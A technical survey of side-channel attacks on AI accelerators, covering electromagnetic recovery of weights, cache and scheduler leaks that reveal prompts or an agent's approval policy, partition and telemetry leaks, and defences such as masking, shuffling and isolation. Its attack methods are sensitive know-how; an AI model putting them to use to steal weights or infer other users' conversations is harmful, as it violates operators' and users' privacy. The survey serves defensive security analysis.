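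A convolutional layer applies the same weights to every part of an image, so each weight affects a trace at several moments. When the team combined measurements from three of these moments, the correct value of one example weight ranked first among the candidates after just over 10,000 traces.

The attack also relied on carefully chosen inputs. Each result depended on four 8-bit weights, which have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. The researchers set three of the four inputs to zero so that the result depended on one weight, which has 256 possible values. They estimate that recovering all four weights together would take more traces.

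The Jetson's packaging leaves the silicon exposed, and infrared light passes through silicon, so the team could photograph the chip's internal layout and find its processing units without cutting it open. *LLMscope* (2026) relies on the same property for optical probing, in which an attacker typically shines infrared light on the transistors and measures how the reflection changes as they switch. Because optical probing requires specialized equipment and exposed silicon, it is mainly a threat from someone who has the device in a laboratory.

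For the far-field test, Horvath and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on an RTX 4090 graphics card and placed an antenna up to a metre away. A common estimate puts the start of the far field at 2D²/λ, where D is the size of the source and λ is the wavelength. For a chip 2.5 cm across and a wavelength of 12 cm, this gives about 1 cm, although other parts of the card may also radiate, which would make D larger.

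The researchers first tested whether the emissions depended on the weights by comparing traces recorded with a fixed weight to traces recorded with random values in its place. With 300,000 traces, they could detect the effect of changing a single weight. This test shows that information leaks, but recovering the weight is much harder. They could also tell from the antenna signal how many tokens the model had generated, because each token requires a separate pass through the network.

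The team tried to recover one weight in each of three matrices, assuming that the attacker already knew the seven other weights that contributed to the same result. Weights in the model's first layer fall within a limited range, so each target weight had only 5,106 possible values. With 2 million traces recorded from a metre away through glass, the correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. Half as many traces, recorded at 25 cm without the glass, gave better results. Horvath and colleagues describe the test as a proof of concept and say that exploiting the leak is not yet practical.

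### Recovering what users type and read

An attacker may be able to learn about a model's users without knowing its weights. Mohammadi and colleagues cite experiments that reconstructed input images from the power use of FPGA accelerators, in one case without knowing the model's parameters. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions* (2025) presents an attack that uses electromagnetic emissions to infer only private attributes of the input and output, on the grounds that these are often what an attacker wants.

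Alhalawani and colleagues tried to recover a language model's words. They ran Llama 3.2 1B on the CPU of a Raspberry Pi 5, so the result does not yet apply to accelerators. Before choosing a token, the model represents the text so far as a list of 2,048 numbers, called the hidden state. It multiplies this list by a large matrix to score all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. On the Raspberry Pi, the multiplication took about 22.5 milliseconds and produced a long, regular signal that depended on the hidden state.

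The team recorded 120,750 traces while the model produced one of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "depression". They converted each trace into a spectrogram, an image that shows the strength of each frequency over time, and trained an image classifier on 70% of them. It identified the word in 97.2% of held-out traces. Accuracy was lower with fewer training traces, at 66% with 100 per word and 89% with 250. Classifiers trained on the raw signal were right only 5% to 7% of the time, compared with 2% for random guessing.

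The classifier could only choose from those 50 words. To cover the whole vocabulary, the team trained another network to estimate the hidden state from a trace, then used the model's published weights to score every token. This method gave the right token 94.3% of the time for the 50 training words. For 25 words outside the training set, the best version ranked the correct token in the top 100 in 67% of cases but almost never in the top five. The guesses were often close in meaning to the correct word, such as "doctor" and "patient" for "clinic", so the attack may reveal the subject of an answer but not the exact words.

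Alhalawani and colleagues then used the estimated hidden state to reconstruct the prompt. In 1,024 tests, the reconstruction contained the secret word 88.7% of the time. However, every prompt asked the model to say "hello" followed by one word and nothing else. Such prompts are much easier to reconstruct than an ordinary conversation, where the attacker does not know the form of the sentence.

The experiment also fixed the processor's clock speed and used a signal from the device to mark when the relevant computation began. A real attacker would have to find that moment in the trace, handle a changing clock speed and perhaps train on a different copy of the device. The researchers expect pattern matching and recordings from several sessions to solve some of these problems, but they did not test this.

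### Could an attacker steal a frontier model this way?

The table shows how far the published attacks are from a frontier model in a data centre. None of them targeted a data-centre accelerator.

| Attack | Device | What it recovered | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI NN | Arm microcontroller | Architecture and weights of simple networks | Little parallel activity on the chip |
| Kurian and colleagues | Google Edge TPU | Layer settings, with 99.91% accuracy | No weights |
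| BarraCUDA | Jetson GPUs | Weights of convolutional layers | Millions of traces |
| Xiao and colleagues | Five consumer GPUs, up to 6 m away | Layer numbers and types (97.6%) and settings (94.0%) | No weights |
| Horvath and colleagues, near field | Jetson Orin Nano | All 288 weights of one layer | 100,000 to 300,000 traces on average, with chosen inputs |
| Horvath and colleagues, far field | RTX 4090, 1 m away | One of three weights exactly | 2 million traces, with seven related weights already known |
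| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 processor | One of 50 known words, with 97.2% accuracy | Fixed prompt and clock speed |

A model with 70 billion weights has about 240 million times as many as the layer recovered in Kraken. The amount of analysis would grow by the same factor, but the number of traces would not, because a single trace contains information about many weights. An attacker cannot set a language model's internal inputs to zero at will, because each token corresponds to a fixed list of numbers. In the Llama test, each Tensor Core result depended on eight weights. Horvath and colleagues calculate that recovering one weight could mean testing up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, or about 18 trillion, even if the attacker could hold the contribution of the other seven constant.

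Testing that many combinations for each of 70 billion weights, against 100,000 traces, would take at least 10²⁹ operations. Training a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, so the attacker could train roughly 20,000 models with the same computation. This obstacle would largely disappear if someone found a way to observe each multiplication inside a Tensor Core, because the attacker would then have to test only about 5,000 values per weight. Nobody appears to have done this, and it is unclear exactly how Tensor Cores calculate their intermediate sums.

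Larger chips also produce more noise. The Jetson Orin Nano has eight active processing units, while NVIDIA's Rubin has 224. If a sensor picked up all the units equally and their activity was independent, the correlation would fall with the square root of their number, and the attacker would need 28 times as many traces on Rubin. An attack that took 277,000 traces on the Jetson would take almost 8 million on Rubin. A probe close to one unit would pick up less noise from the others, but the attacker might have to repeat the measurements at many units.

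Batching makes the measurements even harder. Kraken's tests for weight leakage used batches of 32 or 128 copies of the same input, so all the copies contributed to the same signal. On a busy server, most of the batch would be other customers' prompts, which the attacker could not use to make predictions.

The strongest attacks also require a probe close to the chip. Horvath and colleagues warn that removing the heatsink from even a consumer card can damage it or make it shut down. Operators usually split the largest models across several accelerators, so an attacker would have to measure every one. An insider with this much access could often copy the weights more easily through software, unless confidential computing prevented it.

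These measurements also require storage and laboratory time. The Raspberry Pi study produced about 1.4 trillion samples to recognise 50 words on one small device.

These obstacles support the view of Adnan Siraj Rakin, a Binghamton University researcher who works on recovering model weights. In an April 2026 post on Computer Architecture Today, the blog of the ACM's computer architecture group, he calls exact recovery of large networks "practically impossible" and says that no existing side channel can reliably recover billions of weights. This is his personal assessment of the published attacks, and better measurements could change it. For now, no experiment supports the claim that an attacker could copy a whole frontier model from its emissions.

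### What partial leakage still allows

Rakin thinks attackers should aim for a model that behaves like the original on the inputs they care about, even if its weights differ. Side channels could help by revealing which weights are zero, the sign of each weight, or how many bits each one uses. The attacker would then train the rest of the copy. He acknowledges that this usually assumes access to some of the training data, which the attacker may not have.

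An attacker can learn a little about a quantised model's weights before taking any measurements. Software often divides the weights into blocks and sets each block's scale from its largest weight, so at least one weight in each block must have the largest possible stored value. The attacker doesn't know which one.

Knowing the architecture also makes other attacks more effective. An attacker can build a substitute with the same layers and use it to design images that fool the original. Xiao and colleagues found that the architectures their method recovered improved such attacks. The substitute can also help an attacker work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The architecture is less valuable when the victim uses a well-known open model, since the attacker only has to identify which one.

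Fine-tuned open models are probably a more realistic target for weight theft. Many developers adapt them with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices alongside them. An attacker can download the original weights and would only need to steal the LoRA matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers, a typical LoRA addition of rank 16 has 131,072, less than 1% as many. Horvath and colleagues suggest this target for both near-field and far-field attacks, but they did not recover a complete set of LoRA weights. An attacker would still have to deal with the fixed inputs of a language model.

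### Masking, shuffling, noise and shielding

Most defences are designed to require more traces than an attacker can practically collect. With encryption, the owner can also replace a key after a certain number of uses. But a deployed model may keep the same weights for months, so someone who holds the device can keep recording for much longer.

Masking splits each secret into random parts. A weight of 50 might become 13 and 37 in one run, then 70 and −20 in the next. If the input is 3, the chip calculates 13 × 3 = 39 and 37 × 3 = 111, then adds the two results to get 150, the same as 50 × 3. Neither part reveals the weight on its own, provided the chip generates new random parts each time and doesn't handle the original weight during the computation.

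Splitting every weight in two at least doubles the number of multiplications and requires a constant supply of random numbers. Storing both parts also doubles the memory needed for weights and the time to read them, which would be an especially serious problem for language models. Non-linear steps need more complicated methods, since applying them to each part separately gives the wrong answer. Masking works better with whole numbers than with floating-point numbers, which introduce rounding errors and hide the original value less completely.

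An attacker can try to defeat masking by combining measurements of both parts of a weight. Cryptographers developed this technique for that purpose, and Kraken adapted it to reduce the number of traces needed from an unmasked network. Combining measurements also combines their noise, so masking works best on a chip that is already noisy. Splitting each weight into three parts gives more protection but adds correspondingly more overhead.

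Shuffling runs the calculations in a random order. If a multiplication can happen at any of nine moments, the correlation at each moment falls to about a ninth, and the attacker needs 81 times as many traces. An attacker who adds together the signal from all nine moments needs only about nine times as many. GPUs already vary the timing slightly because a given warp does not always run in the same clock cycle, but Horvath and colleagues recovered much of the scattered signal by averaging over several cycles.

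For language models, Alhalawani and colleagues suggest randomising the order of the calculations that score the next token. A completely random order would slow a GPU because GPUs read memory most efficiently in long, regular blocks. Shuffling only the weights already on the chip should slow it less, but would give the attacker fewer positions to search.

A chip can also add noise by switching unused circuits at random. Doubling the total noise roughly halves a weak correlation and quadruples the number of traces needed. The extra switching consumes power and produces heat, which accelerators already have trouble removing. An attacker who can repeat the same input can average out much of the noise. The far-field test in Kraken averaged 500 traces per input, which would reduce random noise by a factor of about 22.

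Metal shielding is the simplest protection against someone measuring emissions from a distance, and Horvath and colleagues expect it to be sufficient for that purpose without masking or shuffling. The enclosure still needs openings for cooling and cables, and it does not prevent someone from measuring the power supply. Edge devices would also need masking or shuffling, since anyone holding the device can remove the metal.

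## Leaks between programs that share an accelerator

Most power and electromagnetic attacks need an instrument near the chip. A customer who shares an accelerator with another customer can learn some of the same things without one, by timing their own program while the other customer's program runs. When both programs need the same part of the chip at once, which engineers call contention, one has to wait, and the delay reveals that the other was active.

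Suppose an attacker and a victim share a cache in which each group of addresses has room for 16 blocks of data. The attacker fills one group with 16 blocks of its own, waits briefly, then reads them again and times each read. If every read is fast, nobody else used that group. If some are slow, the victim loaded data that pushed the attacker's blocks out of the cache. The attacker hasn't read any of the victim's data but now knows roughly which addresses the victim used, and when. This is called Prime+Probe. A shared link leaks similarly, because a transfer takes longer when another program is using it.

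Researchers often start by building a covert channel, in which two programs cooperate to pass a message through such delays. This measures how much information a shared part can carry. A side-channel attack is harder because the victim isn't trying to send anything.

### Early attacks and fixes

*Leaky DNN* (2020) inferred the structure of neural networks from how a GPU switches between programs. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) extended cache attacks to servers with several GPUs and noted that hardware partitioning, one possible defence, was unavailable on servers with NVIDIA's older Pascal and Volta chips. LeftoverLocals, which the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024, let one program read data that another had left in a small, fast memory, without relying on timing. Some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear this memory between programs. The researchers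 used the flaw to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. The vendors released or announced updates that clear the memory on at least some products. Contention between programs is harder to fix because it results from sharing the hardware.

### Caches and the words in a prompt

In ordinary attention, a language model reads its whole KV cache, so its memory accesses depend mainly on the length of the text. Sparse attention saves time by reading only the entries for the tokens that seem most relevant, perhaps 10% of the cache. The choice of tokens depends on what the user wrote, so the memory accesses do too. In *SPARLEAK*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) compared two medical questions that differed only in the illness, obesity or asthma, and found that the model attended most to different parts of the same system prompt.

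In one attack, the attacker runs an ordinary program on the same unpartitioned GPU as a chatbot. The chatbot puts the same public system prompt before every question and keeps that prompt's keys and values in the same place in memory. The attacker can therefore work out in advance which of its own addresses compete with those keys and values for cache space.

While the model processes the question, the attacker measures how much of the attacker's data the model pushes out of the L2 cache. This shows roughly how often the model read each page of memory. The method builds on *INVALIDATE+COMPARE* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a way to detect such cache changes without a timer. While the model writes its answer, the attacker monitors the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small cache of recent address translations. A slow translation suggests that the model used a page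 competing for the same TLB space when it generated the latest token.

Each page holds the keys and values of several tokens, which obscures the activity of individual tokens. The team estimated that activity from the typical shape of sparse attention, then trained classifiers on the estimates. In one test, the estimation step raised accuracy at identifying the illness from 70% to 85%.

Chen and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on an NVIDIA L20 card, using three kinds of sparse attention. The two headline figures measure different things:

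- **90.9% for questions.** This is the average share of correct guesses about an attribute of the question, such as the illness (60 options) or the patient's gender (two options). The attacker picks from a known list and does not recover the question's wording. Accuracy for blood type ranged from 55% to almost 100%, depending on the model and the kind of sparse attention.
- **87.3% for answers.** This is the average share of an answer's tokens that the attack recovered correctly. It chose each token from a set prepared from similar answers, so it could not recover an unusual name or number outside that set.

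The main tests assumed that the model and its settings were public, so the attacker could train on a copy. Training took about an hour for questions and 13 to 20 hours for answers. If the model was secret, the attacker could send their own questions to the chatbot and measure the responses on the shared GPU. Success rates were almost the same, at 91.0% and 86.7%. The attack slowed the chatbot by less than 8%, which an operator could easily mistake for normal variation.

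Larger memory pages might weaken the attack. The team tested the reconstruction step separately on simulated pages of 5 to 20 tokens, but a 2 MB page could hold about 70 to 200 tokens, based on the paper's figures.

The team also tried a defence that replaces some of the selected tokens with random ones. On financial questions to Llama 3, replacing 30% of the tokens lowered the attack's average success rate only from 90% to 73%. It also cut the model's ROUGE score, which measures how closely an answer matches a reference text, from 0.48 to 0.16.

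### Schedulers and an agent's instructions

Under time slicing, a program that repeatedly times a short task can detect when another program ran and for how long. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used these timings to recover the architecture of a victim's neural network.

In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) applied the same measurement to AI agents, which send messages, change files and take other actions for a user. They wanted to learn whether an agent's private instructions required it to ask for approval before a consequential action. An attacker who hides malicious instructions in web pages or documents would prefer agents that don't ask.

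The leak arises in mixture-of-experts models, where the private instructions influence which experts process each later token. Some serving software runs each chosen expert as a separate piece of work, so the choice of experts affects the running time. The team gave a Qwen model on an A100 two opposite instructions of equal length, followed by identical tasks. For actions that nobody had approved, the attack identified the instruction with 94.2% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Across all the tasks, accuracy was 88.8% when both instructions led to the same decision, so the attack revealed more than the agent's actions would have.

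These results required favourable conditions. The attacker knew both possible instructions, the exact tasks and the order of requests, and had profiled each task on the same GPU. No third customer was using the GPU. The measurements raised the agent's typical response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. Measuring less often reduced this to 3.8 seconds, but accuracy fell to 62.5%. An operator who monitored response times should notice the more accurate version of the attack.

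Exposure also depends on the serving software. Fu and colleagues found that vLLM, a widely used serving program, launched the same sequence of kernels for every generated token. vLLM therefore looks less exposed, but they checked only how it generates answers, and their attack observed the processing of prompts. Another remedy is to have a separate program, instead of the model, apply the approval rule to each proposed action. In a test with fixed types of action, this reduced the classifier's accuracy to 47% on the cases it could classify, about the same as guessing.

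### Private facts that remain in a model's state

Some newer language models replace part of the KV cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that the model updates with every token. Removing a private message from the visible conversation does not remove its influence on those numbers. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that private facts could still be inferred from the state after the conversation had moved to public topics.

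The researchers also ran a model in one partition of an A100 and inferred a user's age from the whole card's power use while the model handled public requests. The attacker used telemetry, not contention, and needed only an ordinary account on the host and a service that let them add requests to the victim's session. Few services would knowingly give a stranger this access, so the result matters most where several users or programs share a session.

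### Hardware partitions

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the L2 cache between partitions, so one customer's data should not be able to push out another's. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this on an H100 but found a different way for activity in one partition to affect another.

The leak comes from memory barriers, which make a GPU finish earlier memory operations before it starts later ones. A barrier in one partition also causes activity in the cache of the others, where it slows one kind of memory read. Starting a kernel triggers a barrier, so an attacker who times these reads can tell when a neighbour starts kernels. Different language models start kernels in different patterns, which the attacker can use to identify the model and to tell when it is reading the prompt and when it is writing the answer. The attacker can then estimate the number of tokens from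 how long each stage lasts. The method does not reveal which addresses the victim uses, so it gives much less detail than SparLeak.

NVIDIA presents MIG as a way to offer confidential computing on part of a GPU. Gu and colleagues could not test this combination because NVIDIA had not yet released the driver for it. They also warned AMD about a similar partitioning feature on its MI300X but had no card to test.

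According to the survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), MIG also did not securely divide the last level of the TLB, and earlier researchers built a covert channel through it. Software partitioning has a similar weakness. Jin, Guo and Zhang used the TLB to attack one virtual machine from another on virtualised NVIDIA GPUs.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports two more leaks in NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor and a Hopper GPU. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly. Hardware counters track these reads, and the driver moves a page into the GPU's own memory after 256 reads. All partitions share a limited set of counters, so if a neighbour's reads take over a counter, the attacker's page moves later than expected. The partitions also share a driver, so one customer's activity can delay another's page moves.

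Two cooperating programs in different partitions used these delays to exchange about 8,500 bits a second with a 1.5% error rate. At that speed, sending a 256-bit key would take a fraction of a second, but copying a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights would take more than four years. The team also used the driver delays as a side channel, identifying language models with around 90% accuracy and estimating the number of tokens processed to within about five on average. They could also infer some of a neighbour's CPU activity when that neighbour was not using the GPU.

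NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who distrust each other do not share NVLink, its high-speed link. The researchers reply that their attack does not require a shared NVLink, and their measurements support this, since both programs ran on a single GH200. The leak is coarse, as NVIDIA says, but an operator that promises to keep customers' workloads private should still take it seriously.

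### Links between GPUs

Large models run on several GPUs connected by NVLink, and programs on different GPUs can compete for the link. *NVBleed* (2025) describes what its researchers believe is the first attack to exploit communication between GPUs, partly through NVLink performance counters that ordinary users can read. An attacker can also use a link to reach another GPU's L2 cache. In a separate test for PolicySniff, a cooperating program sent data over NVLink by causing contention in that cache, and the receiver got 99.994% of the bits right.

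Such attacks may be harder on an H100 with confidential computing. According to the 2024 survey, the attacker needs access to the other GPU's memory, which this mode may block, and the H100's larger cache takes more work to fill and monitor. Partitioning one GPU with MIG doesn't completely solve the problem either, because MIG isn't guaranteed to isolate the PCIe connection to the host.

### GATEBLEED and power-saving circuits

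Even when two programs don't compete for hardware, one can reveal its activity to the other by leaving a unit switched on. *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Asher and colleagues) examines AMX, a matrix unit in Intel's Xeon server processors since the fourth generation. The processor saves energy by gradually cutting power to AMX when no program is using it. An AMX operation takes about 50 clock cycles when the unit is fully on and about 20,000 when it is fully off, with three stages in between. An attacker on the same processor core can therefore time one of its own AMX operations to tell whether another program used the unit recently.

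This can reveal whether a record was in the training set because some models do less work when they are confident, and models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on. Such a model might stop after a few layers or send the input to a smaller expert, so AMX goes idle sooner and starts to power down. In this membership inference attack, the attacker submits a record, times AMX and judges whether the record was in the training set. The attack tests a record the attacker already has and does not extract unknown data, despite the title of NC State's *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data*.

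The timing signal was very strong, but the evidence about real models is weaker. The attack was 99% accurate on a six-layer network for handwritten digits and 81% accurate on a transformer, where it flagged 78% of training sentences and 16% of others. At the transformer's rates, if one in every hundred candidate records had been in the training set, fewer than 5% of the flagged records would be from that set.

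The transformer also suited the attack. Kalyanapu and colleagues trained it on 784 sentences, gave its two experts different depths and designed it to send most training examples to the shallower one. They could always tell which expert ran when the depths differed by eight layers or more. Accuracy fell to 69% with a difference of three layers and was no better than guessing with two. Many mixture-of-experts models use experts of the same size and would probably leak much less this way. The team calls the transformer results upper bounds.

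A Lenovo firmware update in June 2024 removed the deepest power-saving stages, but the membership attack still works. Keeping AMX always on would close the leak but use up to 12% more power, while keeping it off between operations would add 35% to running time. NC State quotes a researcher who calls such overheads unacceptable in production. The paper presents resetting AMX whenever the core switches programs as a more promising fix. This stops the attacks on models and uses 2% to 9% more power at typical switching rates.

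### How realistic are these attacks?

An attacker must first be able to run code on the victim's accelerator. Large cloud providers mostly rent out whole data-centre GPUs, but some also sell fractions. Microsoft's NVadsA10 v5 virtual machines start at a sixth of an A10 card, and Amazon's G6f machines start at an eighth of an L4, so two customers could share one card. Smaller providers and university clusters may share GPUs through containers, as Nazaraliyev and colleagues assume for the GH200. Many companies also share GPUs among their own teams, in which case the attacker would be a colleague or a compromised program.

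The attacks require different positions and different knowledge of the victim.

| Attack | Tested hardware | What the attacker shares | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparLeak | L20 | An unpartitioned GPU | The system prompt, and either the model or a way to query it |
| PolicySniff | A100 | The same GPU or the same MIG partition | The model, both possible instructions and the tasks |
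| Behind Bars | H100 | A GPU, from a different partition | Timing patterns of the possible models |
| PAGE404 | GH200 | A GPU and driver, from a different partition | Timing patterns of the possible workloads |
| GATEBLEED, membership attack | Xeon processor with AMX | A processor core | A candidate record and a way to query the model |

SparLeak is the greatest threat to the content of conversations, but it doesn't work across properly separated caches and TLBs. The attacks that cross partitions mostly reveal the type of model and the length of the text. The published evidence therefore suggests that MIG blocks the most detailed leaks but doesn't hide what kind of work is running in a neighbouring partition.

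The effect of noise on these attacks is harder to judge. Chen and colleagues say that SparLeak kept over 90% of its effectiveness under realistic system noise and changes to the model. Several other programs running heavily on the same accelerator would make PolicySniff's measurements much less clear. A server that handles many users at once would also mix their memory accesses.

Customers who can only send prompts cannot run these measurements, but they may be able to exploit a server that reuses cached prompt openings across conversations. In the recurrent-state paper, Fu and colleagues' survey of earlier work describes PromptPeek, which reconstructs other users' prompts by detecting this reuse. The attack requires no code on the GPU, so many more people could attempt it. Giving each customer a separate prompt cache should prevent it, though the server would have to repeat some work.

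### Four ways to separate customers

Dedicated hardware gives the strongest protection, because nobody else is on it to measure delays. But it costs the most for small jobs, since a customer who needs a seventh of a GPU must pay for a whole one. A private GPU does not prevent NVBleed or GATEBLEED, so the customer should also ask for dedicated links and processor cores.

Partitioning keeps more of the hardware in use. In PolicySniff, a program that used time slicing to detect activity worked well inside the victim's partition but detected nothing from a neighbouring one. An operator should therefore never put two customers in one partition. The leaks through barriers and page moves will remain until NVIDIA changes the hardware or driver.

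Constant access patterns remove the leak by making the program do the same work for every input. For sparse attention, this could mean reading all the keys and values every time. If the model normally reads 10% of them, it would have to do ten times as many reads, which would remove the benefit of sparse attention. Padding that hides only part of the pattern adds less work, but it can miss the part that leaks. GATEBLEED still detected early exits when the researchers padded every run to the same length, because the padding did not use AMX.

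Memory-layout randomisation mainly protects against attackers who try to copy a model. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) shuffles a model's weights in GPU memory so that someone who copies the raw memory or records PCIe traffic cannot easily reassemble the model. The paper reports speeds close to normal and describes its aim as making theft harder, not impossible. Shuffling the weights would not hide the delays that a co-tenant measures. Regularly moving the system prompt's keys and values might disrupt SparLeak, which relies on them staying in place, but nobody appears to have tested this.

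| Defence | Protection against co-tenants | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated hardware | Stops contention on the GPU; shared links and processor cores need separate protection | Unused capacity |
| Partitioning | Stops ordinary L2 cache attacks; still reveals model type and text length | Fixed partition sizes |
| Constant access patterns | Can remove a specific leak completely | Extra computation and memory reads, up to ten times the reads in the example above |
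| Memory-layout randomisation | Little against timing; makes copied memory harder to use | Small slowdown, according to its designers |

For a service that handles private conversations, a whole GPU per customer is the safest choice. If that costs too much, one customer per MIG partition is a reasonable compromise, provided the customer accepts that other customers on the same GPU may learn which model it runs and how long its prompts are. Time slicing between customers who do not trust each other is hard to justify because it exposes them to both SparLeak and PolicySniff.

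## Leaks through power readings, counters and other telemetry

A co-tenant can learn about a neighbour by timing its own programs and looking for small delays. Telemetry can reveal similar information without this timing, because the accelerator measures its own activity and other users of the machine can often read the measurements.

### What accelerators report, and to whom

Operators use telemetry to control cooling, stay within power limits and find failing cards. On NVIDIA cards, programs get it from the driver through the NVML library or the nvidia-smi command. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) lists nine readings that every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation provides: GPU and memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and PCIe traffic in each direction.

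Cluster monitoring software collects these readings from many machines. NVIDIA's version, DCGM, also collects data on Tensor Core activity and NVLink traffic. Servers also have a management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that works even when the operating system isn't running.

| Interface | Readings | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA driver (NVML, nvidia-smi) | Power, temperature, clocks, utilisation, memory use, PCIe traffic, memory errors | Any user |
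| NVIDIA performance counters | Detailed counts of events such as memory accesses | Administrators, on recent cards |
| Cluster monitoring | Driver readings from many machines, and sometimes more detailed activity | People to whom the operator gives access |
| Management controller | Temperatures, fan speeds and power for the whole server | People with a login to the controller |
| Intel RAPL | Energy used by the processor and memory | Administrators on Linux; any user before late 2020 |
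| Apple sensors | Power, temperature and clock speed | Any user, as of 2023 |
| Google phone sensors | Power and clock speed; temperature | Any user for the first two, as of 2023; privileged programs for temperature |

The Apple and Google entries come from *Hot Pixels* (Taneja, Kim and colleagues, 2023). A cloud company can be stricter than these defaults, but partitioning a card does not automatically hide its readings. Fu and colleagues gave a container one small MIG partition of an A100 and found that an ordinary program inside the container could read the whole card's power use.

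### How a slow sensor can leak

Software readings are far slower than probe measurements. The table compares them with the timing of a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights and 80 layers on a Rubin GPU. Reading the weights from memory takes at least 6.4 milliseconds per token, or about 0.08 milliseconds per layer. The five-second training step is an assumption.

| Time between readings | Tokens | Layers | Training steps |
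|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 reading per 157 tokens | 1 reading per 12,600 layers | 5 readings per step |
| 143 milliseconds | 1 reading per 22 tokens | 1 reading per 1,800 layers | 35 readings per step |
| 20 milliseconds | 1 reading per 3 tokens | 1 reading per 250 layers | 250 readings per step |
| 0.1 microseconds (external probe) | 64,000 readings per token | 800 readings per layer | 50 million readings per step |

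Software readings can track training steps but not individual layers. They also capture any difference that lasts for a whole run, such as the higher power use of a larger model.

To detect smaller differences, an attacker needs the victim to repeat the same computation many times. Averaging the readings cancels much of the random error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of readings. If two possible secrets change the power by d watts, and each reading has a random error of σ watts, the number of readings needed for each secret is:

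**n = 2(zσ / d)²**

Here z is the required ratio of the difference to its uncertainty. With a difference of 0.01 watts, a random error of 1 watt and z = 4, the attacker needs 320,000 readings for each secret, which takes about 1.8 hours per secret at 50 readings a second. Rounding the readings to whole watts would not prevent the attack, because the random error pushes some readings up to the next watt and others down, and the attacker can work out the fraction of a watt from the proportion rounded up.

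Averaging does not remove slow drift, such as that caused by a card warming up, so Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, let their GPU cool to 28°C before each recording.

### PLATYPUS and Hot Pixels

*PLATYPUS* (Lipp, Kogler and colleagues, 2020) showed that averaging can recover secrets even from slowly updated power readings. The attack used Intel's RAPL power-reporting interface, which any Linux user could read at the time. RAPL updated its figure for the whole processor once a millisecond, and the processor completes millions of clock cycles in that time. An ordinary program using correlation analysis could still recover encryption keys from the Linux kernel and from SGX, Intel's protected area for sensitive programs. This took 26 hours on a quiet machine and 277 hours under realistic conditions.

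The team also used this interface to find the kernel's location in memory within 20 seconds. GPUBreach relies on this kind of leak.

One older Intel processor's energy readings revealed which instructions it ran but not the data, because the processor estimated its energy use instead of measuring it. According to eeNews Europe's *Tool attacks Intel chips via power meter*, Intel similarly changed its processors to report modelled energy when SGX is on, and a Linux update removed ordinary users' access to RAPL. The processor change was necessary because SGX has to protect programs from the machine's administrator, who can still read RAPL. Windows and macOS were less exposed because RAPL needs an extra Intel driver there, as Oberhuber (2025) notes in *Software-based Power Attacks*.

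Taneja and colleagues extended this work to GPUs and Arm processors. They found that the most revealing reading depends on what limits the chip. A well-cooled NVIDIA RTX 3060 kept a constant clock speed, while its power (correlation 0.96) and temperature (0.91) rose with the number of bits that changed. The chip in a fanless MacBook Air slowed down to avoid overheating, and its clock speed and power depended on the data.

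In one test, an ordinary program used a Mac's GPU power and clock readings to guess which of 100 websites the user had opened. The team trained the classifier on one Mac and tested it on another, where its top choice was right 27% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing.

Their best-known attack needed no sensor access, so blocking the sensors would not stop it. A malicious web page applied a demanding graphics filter to a pixel that it could not read directly. White pixels contain more 1s than black ones, so processing them slowed the GPU more, and the page timed the difference. The attack recovered 70% to 90% of the pixels in a test image, but each pixel took about 8 seconds on an AMD card.

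### Identifying models and users from GPU readings

Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded an NVIDIA A40's power and temperature seven times a second for two minutes while it ran one of eight published language models. They did not need administrator rights. A classifier identified the model's family with 89% accuracy on average. Always naming the largest family would have scored 50%, because four of the eight models belonged to it. In the two families with more than one model, the classifier then identified the version every time. For eight vision models, the average accuracy in identifying the family was 85%. Running a second program on the GPU hardly reduced the accuracy for language models.

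Every model in the test set was also in the training set, so the experiment shows that an attacker can recognise known models, but not that an attacker can work out an unfamiliar design. The paper describes an attacker in a neighbouring MIG partition, but the A40 does not support MIG. The container test on the A100 confirms that such an attacker could read the power, although nobody ran this classifier there. Fu and colleagues also describe Veiled Pathways, an earlier attack that crossed MIG partitions and identified a neighbour's language model from NVML's PCIe traffic figures.

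In the age experiment by Fu and colleagues, the attacker tried to learn about a user instead of the model. As in PolicySniff, the leak came from the model's choice of experts, which here depended on the user's earlier messages. The attacker sent a fixed public request that ran the user's session alongside copies of a reference session. If the user's session used different experts from the reference, the GPU did more work.

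Running a few extra experts takes too little time for a 20-millisecond sensor to detect. The experiment therefore repeated the work until the differences added up to about a second, and the attacker looked for the drop in power when the GPU finished. Comparisons with four reference sessions gave four measurements, which a trained model used to estimate the user's age. The recordings took more than five minutes per user.

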